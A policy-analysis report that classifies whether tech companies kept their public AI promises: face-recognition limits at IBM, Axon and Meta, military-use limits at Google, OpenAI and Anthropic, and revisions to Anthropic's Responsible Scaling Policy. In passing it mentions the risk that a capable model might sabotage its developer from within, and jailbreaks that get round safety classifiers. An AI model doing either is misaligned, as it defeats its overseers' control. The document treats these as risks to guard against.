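About two months after Krishna's letter, the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, signed a £7 million contract with IBM to work on a national police data service. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes IBM's part as a platform through which officers could search police databases, using the Police National Database's existing matching algorithm. IBM could fairly argue that it was not selling its own face recognition software.

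In September 2020 IBM went further and urged the US government to control exports of face recognition. It described one-to-many matching as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling, or other violations", in a statement preserved by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In early 2022 the company appears to have removed the post containing Krishna's letter from its website, according to TechSpot, which relied on archived copies.

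The Home Office hired IBM again in 2023, this time for a system that matches fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers. Wilding reported the deal as a return to the market in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The contract is worth about £55 million and runs from June 2023 to June 2028, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). Officers can use the platform to compare one person's photo with a database, the one-to-many matching IBM had warned about.

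IBM denied any conflict with its promises. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said the platform was not for mass surveillance and that it helped police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photos. According to ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal*, Amnesty International argued that no use of one-to-many face recognition is compatible with human rights law.

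Much of the dispute is about what "general purpose" means, as Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* explains. Krishna's letter did not define the phrase. If it means ready-made software that any customer can buy and use for any task, then a system built for one ministry is not general purpose, and IBM has kept its commitment. But few people who read in June 2020 that IBM was leaving the business over racial profiling would have expected it to build a face-matching system for police three years later.

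IBM's promise is coded as **lapsed** because outsiders can establish that IBM stayed out of the market for a while and then returned without announcing a change of policy. "Withdrawn" doesn't fit because IBM maintains that the promise still stands. "Breached" is arguable, and Amnesty would presumably choose it, but it requires a reading of "general purpose" that IBM never accepted.

### Axon and its ethics board

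Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board of academics, civil liberties advocates and police officials to advise it on AI. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At a minimum, the board wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across races and genders before any police force used the technology this way.

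Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the technology "raises serious ethical concerns" and had technical limits on body cameras, in remarks quoted by Malwarebytes in *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that Axon kept researching face recognition and considering it for its products.

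In 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Smith announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of the board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, including Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired it. Axon paused the drone project and set up a new advisory council. The company kept its promise on face matching for more than three years after the resignations, but the people who had secured that promise no longer had a say in when it would end.

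Axon's limit ended with a trial of its face-recognition cameras in Edmonton, Canada, which the Edmonton Police Service announced on 2 December 2025 in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Up to 50 officers would wear the cameras until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Once an officer switches the camera on, it captures the face of anyone within about four feet and sends it to a cloud service, which compares it with a watch list of about 7,000 people whom the police consider dangerous or want for serious crimes. The system did not alert officers to matches during the trial. Police and Axon said they would delete images that matched nobody.

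Smith called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting, as the Daily Herald and UNB reported. The Edmonton Journal, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, reported that Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the afternoon of the announcement, and that her office warned its review might outlast the trial. In April 2026, Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* still described the trial as under way. Citizen Lab researcher Kate Robertson considered it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

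Axon's commitment lasted almost six and a half years and is coded as **withdrawn**. The board had objected to officers carrying this technology among the public, which is what happened in Edmonton, though Axon could argue that a trial is not a sale and that its promise still stands. "Breached" would be too harsh, because Axon had promised only to wait for the time being and was open about the change.

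### Meta: one feature closed, others opened

For about ten years, Facebook suggested names for the people in its users' photos. In November 2021 Meta, Facebook's newly renamed parent company, announced that it would shut this system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched the feature on, although Meta earned no money from it directly. Meta cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

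The law contributed to Meta's decision to shut down face recognition on Facebook. Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before collecting face templates, and Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit there. Texas obtained another $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024. The shutdown still counts as voluntary because Meta could have continued with proper consent.

Meta gave up only some uses of face recognition. It said in 2021 that the technology remained useful for a narrow set of purposes, such as verifying identity and preventing fraud. In 2024 it began testing face matching to catch scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures and to let people back into locked accounts, both of which it had reserved the right to do.

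Meta's plans for smart glasses are much harder to fit into that list. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature, known internally as NameTag, in the app that works with Meta's glasses. The feature appeared to be designed to identify people the wearer looks at. Horne (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had added core components as early as January, though the feature did not seem to be active and the company said it was only exploring the idea. The software was on 50 million phones, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Meta removed the code within days of WIRED's first report.

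In September, parents and children in Illinois and California sued Meta over the software (AV Club, *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*). A proposed class action accuses the company of collecting millions of Facebook and Instagram photos without consent to build it (The News International, *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos*, 2026). If a court found that Meta had made new face templates from Facebook photos, its 2021 deletion would mean much less.

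Meta's promise is coded as "open" for now. Meta has kept its tagging system shut down for five years, and as far as outsiders know, the software for its glasses did not identify anyone. If Meta launches NameTag, the label should change to "withdrawn", because naming strangers in the street is very different from unlocking an account.

### Revenue, end dates and customers

| Company | Stated end | Business given up | Left outside the promise | Length of the hold | Code |
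|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | None | Little revenue | Systems built for one customer, on IBM's reading | 3 years, 2020–23 | Lapsed |
| Amazon | One year, then "until further notice" | A few police customers paying small sums | Missing-person searches; perhaps federal agencies | Almost 6 years by May 2026 | Open |
| Microsoft | A national law | No existing customers | Federal agencies; police abroad | 6½ years by December 2026 | Open |
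| Axon | None | A product not yet on sale | Research | Almost 6½ years, 2019–25 | Withdrawn |
| Meta | None | A popular free feature | Identity and fraud checks | 5 years by November 2026 | Open |

These holds lasted far longer than most of those on generative models, even though Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and other specialists sold face recognition to police throughout. This competition limited what the promises could achieve for the public, but it did not push Amazon or Microsoft back into the market. For companies of their size, police face recognition is a marginal business with a bad reputation, and leaving it to others costs them little.

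How much a company gives up when it makes a promise is a poor guide to how long the promise will last, because the value of breaking it can grow. IBM gave up a weak product line in 2020, and three years later a single contract offered it about £11 million a year. Axon had no face-matching product to lose in 2019, but police forces are its main customers and cameras are among its main products, so it had more reason to reconsider than a general technology company would. Meta may soon face a similar choice, since face recognition was a convenience on Facebook but could become a selling point for its glasses.

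The terms on which a promise ends also affect how long it lasts and when the company has to explain itself. Amazon's fixed term looked weaker than Microsoft's condition, but it meant the company had to make a public decision in May 2021, while journalists and campaigners were watching. IBM and Axon had set no date, so they did not have to explain themselves until reporters found a contract or a police force announced a trial. Microsoft's promise has lasted mainly because Congress has not acted. If Congress passed even a weak law, Microsoft could start selling to police without breaking its promise.

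Most of the disputes have been about which customers the limits cover. The limits were narrower than the headlines of June 2020, which described companies refusing to sell face recognition to the police. Microsoft excluded only US police departments, IBM excluded only general-purpose software, and Amazon's eventual written terms excluded only face comparison in criminal investigations. Such wording could leave out a ministry, a federal agency or a foreign police force that used the same software for much the same work. Microsoft's promise has caused the least argument of the three, partly because Microsoft named the excluded buyer from the start and then used the same definition in its contracts.

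## Pledges on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published limits on what armed forces may do with their AI. These limits may be more expensive to keep than those on police use, because military contracts can be far larger than the police business that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up. By December 2026, Google and OpenAI had dropped their limits, while Anthropic had kept its own and was in court as a result.

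### Google's list of excluded applications, 2018 to 2025

Google supplied AI to Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

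The principles listed four applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights. Only the promise about weapons is specific enough for outsiders to check, since Google could decide for itself what "overall harm" meant. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The list appeared six months before this record begins but is included because it remained in force until 2025.

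In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles. Four years later, with the principles still in force, Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion.

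The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). It was gone on 4 February, when Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave their reasons in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025). In place of the list, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). When Bloomberg's reporters asked about the missing passage, a spokesperson sent them the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025).

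The privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced a promise with vague language that could allow work on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and Manyika gave reasons to sell AI to democratic governments, which the old list already allowed, but they didn't explain why Google needed the freedom to build weapons. The new wording also rules out very little, because a company can exercise oversight and due diligence while building a weapon.

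Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, and this report classifies it as **withdrawn**. Two named executives defended the new principles on the day Google published them, but journalists had to point out that the pledge was missing.

### OpenAI's ban on military use, to January 2024

OpenAI's usage policy had forbidden "weapons development" and "military and warfare" since at least March 2023. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the policy and left out "military and warfare". Customers still could not use the service to harm themselves or others, and OpenAI gave developing or using weapons as an example.

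Few people noticed the change until a journalist spotted it two days later, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Intercept first reported it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. According to The Decoder, he would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said the wording was vague and raised questions about how OpenAI would enforce it.

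OpenAI also gave a more specific reason, quoted in Army Technology. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the old policy left it unclear whether customers could do this kind of work. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved this problem, but OpenAI instead allowed any military use that did not fall under the ban on harm.

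Within a year, in December 2024, OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, improve its defences against drones. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It announced another deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Amodei told Anthropic's employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked internal memo.

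The code for OpenAI is **lapsed**. The ban had lasted at least nine months, and OpenAI explained its removal only after journalists asked. "Lapsed" fits better than "breached" because OpenAI was helping a military agency secure publicly available software, which is very different from warfare, and OpenAI said the old rule was unclear. "Breached" is still arguable, because OpenAI was doing this work while its policy ruled out military use.

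### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding to. Much of what is known about the dispute over these limits comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested.

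In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

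On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

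Anthropic's formal designation as a supply chain risk came on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

#### The government's argument

The government argued that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. In a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. The America First Policy Institute, which published *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, filed a brief for the government. It argued that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, endangers operations even without intending sabotage.

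Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said, for example, that Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that behaved like this. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic accepted it could do, but a poor reason to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

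Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, since the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. Its remaining argument was that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so the Pentagon has to trust the company that trains each new version, and it no longer trusted Anthropic. Two of the three appeals judges seemed receptive at a hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

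#### Conflicting rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California case concerned the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online and a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

Judge Rita Lin blocked all these measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the procurement law. Officials weakened their own case when Hegseth considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and when Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a contract. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose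 another supplier.

In April, the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. The Pentagon reviewed its decision in June and upheld it, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

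On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to think that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

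Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, and the California decision remained in effect after September. MeriTalk reported in April that, under the same split, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work, but contractors could use it elsewhere and other agencies could still buy it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured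 the executive. However, courts rarely grant such requests, and three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

#### Claude in the Maven system

Project Maven continued without Google. Its main software now comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, and the six-month phase-out allowed this use.

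It is not publicly known whether Claude had any part in the Minab strike. Amodei said in June that he did not know either, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

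If a human approved each strike, Claude could have helped select targets without violating Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot check this itself, because the limits exist only in its contracts and it cannot see what the military asks Claude to do.

The code for Anthropic is **open**, because the company has refused to give up either limit and neither has an end date. The code covers only Anthropic's own conduct, because nobody outside the government can tell whether the military has respected the limits. The limit on autonomous weapons may be temporary. Amodei defended it by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, so Anthropic could drop it for a more reliable model without contradicting that reason.

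### What the limits cost and how they ended

| Company | What it ruled out | How long the limit lasted | What it cost | How it ended | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI for weapons and some surveillance | 6 years 8 months, 2018–25 | The Maven contract; perhaps a chance at a $10 billion contract | New principles, with a blog post | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI | Military and warfare | At least 9 months, to January 2024 | Defence sales, of unknown value | Unannounced edit | Lapsed |
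| Anthropic | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | More than 2 years by December 2026 | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts | Still in force | Open |

Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they all took effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's orders blocked many of them, so the actual loss has probably been much smaller. Even so, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

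No other company covered so far kept a promise under a threat this large. The longest-lasting promises on face recognition had required little sacrifice from the companies that made them, and in 2026 Anthropic itself dropped another promise, to pause training. Publicity may help explain why it kept its promise on military use. After Amodei refused Hegseth in public, giving in would have damaged the company's standing with its employees and customers. OpenAI faced no such pressure when it deleted a line from a policy that few people were reading.

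Anthropic's refusal limits only how the military may use Claude. Hegseth told the company in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Some employees at two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, did share the concerns and filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic. In July, a defence bill before Congress included a clause that, if it became law, would make refusing less risky for other companies by stopping the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

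## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Starting in 2023, Anthropic said it would stop training and releasing more capable models if its protections fell behind. It dropped this promise of its own accord on 24 February 2026. The same day, Hegseth separately gave the company three days to drop its limits on military use.

Some people believe Anthropic had earlier made a broader promise not to advance the frontier of AI, meaning the most capable systems anyone has built. The claim drew attention in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4. Users of the online forum LessWrong recalled hearing such assurances from the company's staff, and said that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had got a similar impression from Amodei.

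Anthropic's public statements were weaker. In a March 2023 essay on AI safety, it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but had prioritized safety research over a public release until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Neither statement ruled out a leading model later. By November 2026, Amodei was openly arguing that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it is ahead, though he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

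The assurance does not count as a case in this record because the evidence for it is people's memories of private conversations, and outsiders can't tell whether the staff were stating a policy or a hope. The promise to pause is much better documented.

### How the policy worked

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. The first version of the policy dealt mainly with testing and developing future models and did not affect existing products.

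The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard to prevent misuse of the model and a security standard to prevent theft of its weights. ASL-2 security was supposed to stop most opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 security was supposed to stop determined thieves without state backing. The ASL-3 deployment standard had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. ASL-4 would have protected the weights against states, but Anthropic never defined it in detail.

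Capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with the promise to pause, had four:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
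| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model with the wrong goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

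Anthropic fully tested a model if it was much more capable than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. If the company then could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger protections.

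If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could keep the model in use with a temporary fix, and the company itself would judge whether the fix was good enough. It would have had to pause only if no temporary fix was good enough.

### The promise and its escape clause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for capability scaling policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its own policy unilaterally. It wrote that perhaps the most notable part was "our commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level.

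The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. It opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless protections kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic repeated the sentence in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) in March and in version 2.2 in May.

All these versions had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote. The 2023 clause said Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". An example was if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

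The 2024 clause, in a footnote, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. A less careful competitor was now enough to justify lower protections, much as in the Carnegie Endowment's sample wording. The policy's opening sentence did not reflect this change.

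Anthropic loosened other rules in October 2024. The first version of its policy had required tests to give warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach a threshold. The second version dropped that figure because Anthropic thought nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It also extended the interval between full tests from three months to six.

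Anthropic had already missed some of these requirements. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls that the company admitted when it published the second version of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk at most. The company deserves credit for admitting them, and the three-day delay hardly matters, but in several cases it responded by relaxing or clarifying the rule it had missed.

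In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it needed ASL-3 protections for the first time. The old rule would have required it to have its ASL-4 tests ready by then.

### Claude Opus 4 and the revision of 14 May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice to make weapons, though it had not established this. Anthropic (2026) later described such cases as a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which undermines a claim that the risk is low but does not show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous,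 and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

The most visible of the new protections were classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans for classifiers that would score an answer while Claude was still writing it. Slower systems would review conversations afterwards, and staff would respond quickly when someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the protections. Vetted customers with a good reason could get exemptions. Anthropic also planned to make all access to the model's weights temporary and to require several people to approve it.

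On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government or under its control. The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Anthropic described this in its log as a minor revision to a footnote.

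Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log attached to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The danger at the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to lead to this than theft of the model, which few employees could carry out anyway. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, the concern is mostly that a model might sabotage Anthropic from within, which requires no theft.

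This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in October 2024, when it set the stricter standard. The log contains no information on whether Anthropic could have met that standard on 22 May. If it could have, the revision made little practical difference. Otherwise, the policy would have required a temporary fix or a delay, and the revision removed that requirement a week before the launch.

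In other respects the policy worked as Anthropic had said it would. The company acted without waiting for proof of danger and built protections that it might otherwise have put off. It later reported that the cost to its business had been reasonable. The episode shows that Anthropic would do demanding work to release a model, but not whether it would have withheld Claude Opus 4 if that work had failed.

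### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, AI R&D-4. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make the written case that its policy required, but would probably not have caused a pause, because ASL-3 security was already in place.

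Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that obligation along with the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced both AI R&D thresholds with one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously interpreted the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, the same way. The new version also dropped ASL-4. Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which RAND, an American research institute, calls Security Level 4. But it wrote of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers without explaining why.

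Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing protections. It promised to keep its ASL-3 measures, or equally strong ones, whatever its rivals did. It also kept the officer who oversees the policy, an anonymous channel for employees to report violations, and a ban on contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Version 3.0 added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. They must also cover the most dangerous models Anthropic uses only internally. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve a report if the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other developers create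 anyway. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model above the new AI R&D threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the AI R&D threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained that risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

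Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them only if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. A promise that depends on a clear lead stops applying once a competitor catches up, which is when competition makes it hard to keep.

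### Anthropic's reasons

The main argument for version 3.0 is that a developer's promise to pause can do harm if others don't pause too. The danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one stops to build protections while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that stopped falls behind and becomes less able to study the most advanced models or influence governments. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all developers held back, but each loses by holding back alone.

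This argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A developer that stops for two years may well lose its influence, but one that is level with its rivals could probably stop for a few weeks without losing it. Anthropic did postpone a training run in November 2026, as Ortutay reported. The argument also depends on the rivals being less careful, and Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Any leading developer could make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause, however dangerous their models become.

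Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that some later protections would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help, but the political climate turned towards competition and growth. The promise to pause had therefore depended on a forecast about governments, which its opening sentence did not mention.

Another reason concerns honesty about test results. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to add very expensive protections or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The tests were ambiguous enough to let it act on that incentive. Attaching lighter requirements to a declaration removes much of the incentive, but it also means that a declaration restricts the company less.

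Anthropic's third reason was that nobody could meet the highest standards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to stop top-priority theft attempts by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This supports version 3.0 less than it seems to, because the old policy required at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's Security Level 4. Anthropic had expected that it might need more than the minimum, but it could have kept the promise for Level 4 and dropped it for Level 5.

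Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. That decision makes this part of its record easier to judge, because a looser standard would have let it report that it had kept its promise.

### GovAI's verdict and the loss of trust

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A report that admits the risks are too high but justifies a release anyway will not cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

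They became more positive after studying the details. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last option, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They valued the Roadmap's concrete goals and the new Risk Reports, particularly because the reports covered models used only inside the company. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They also said that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

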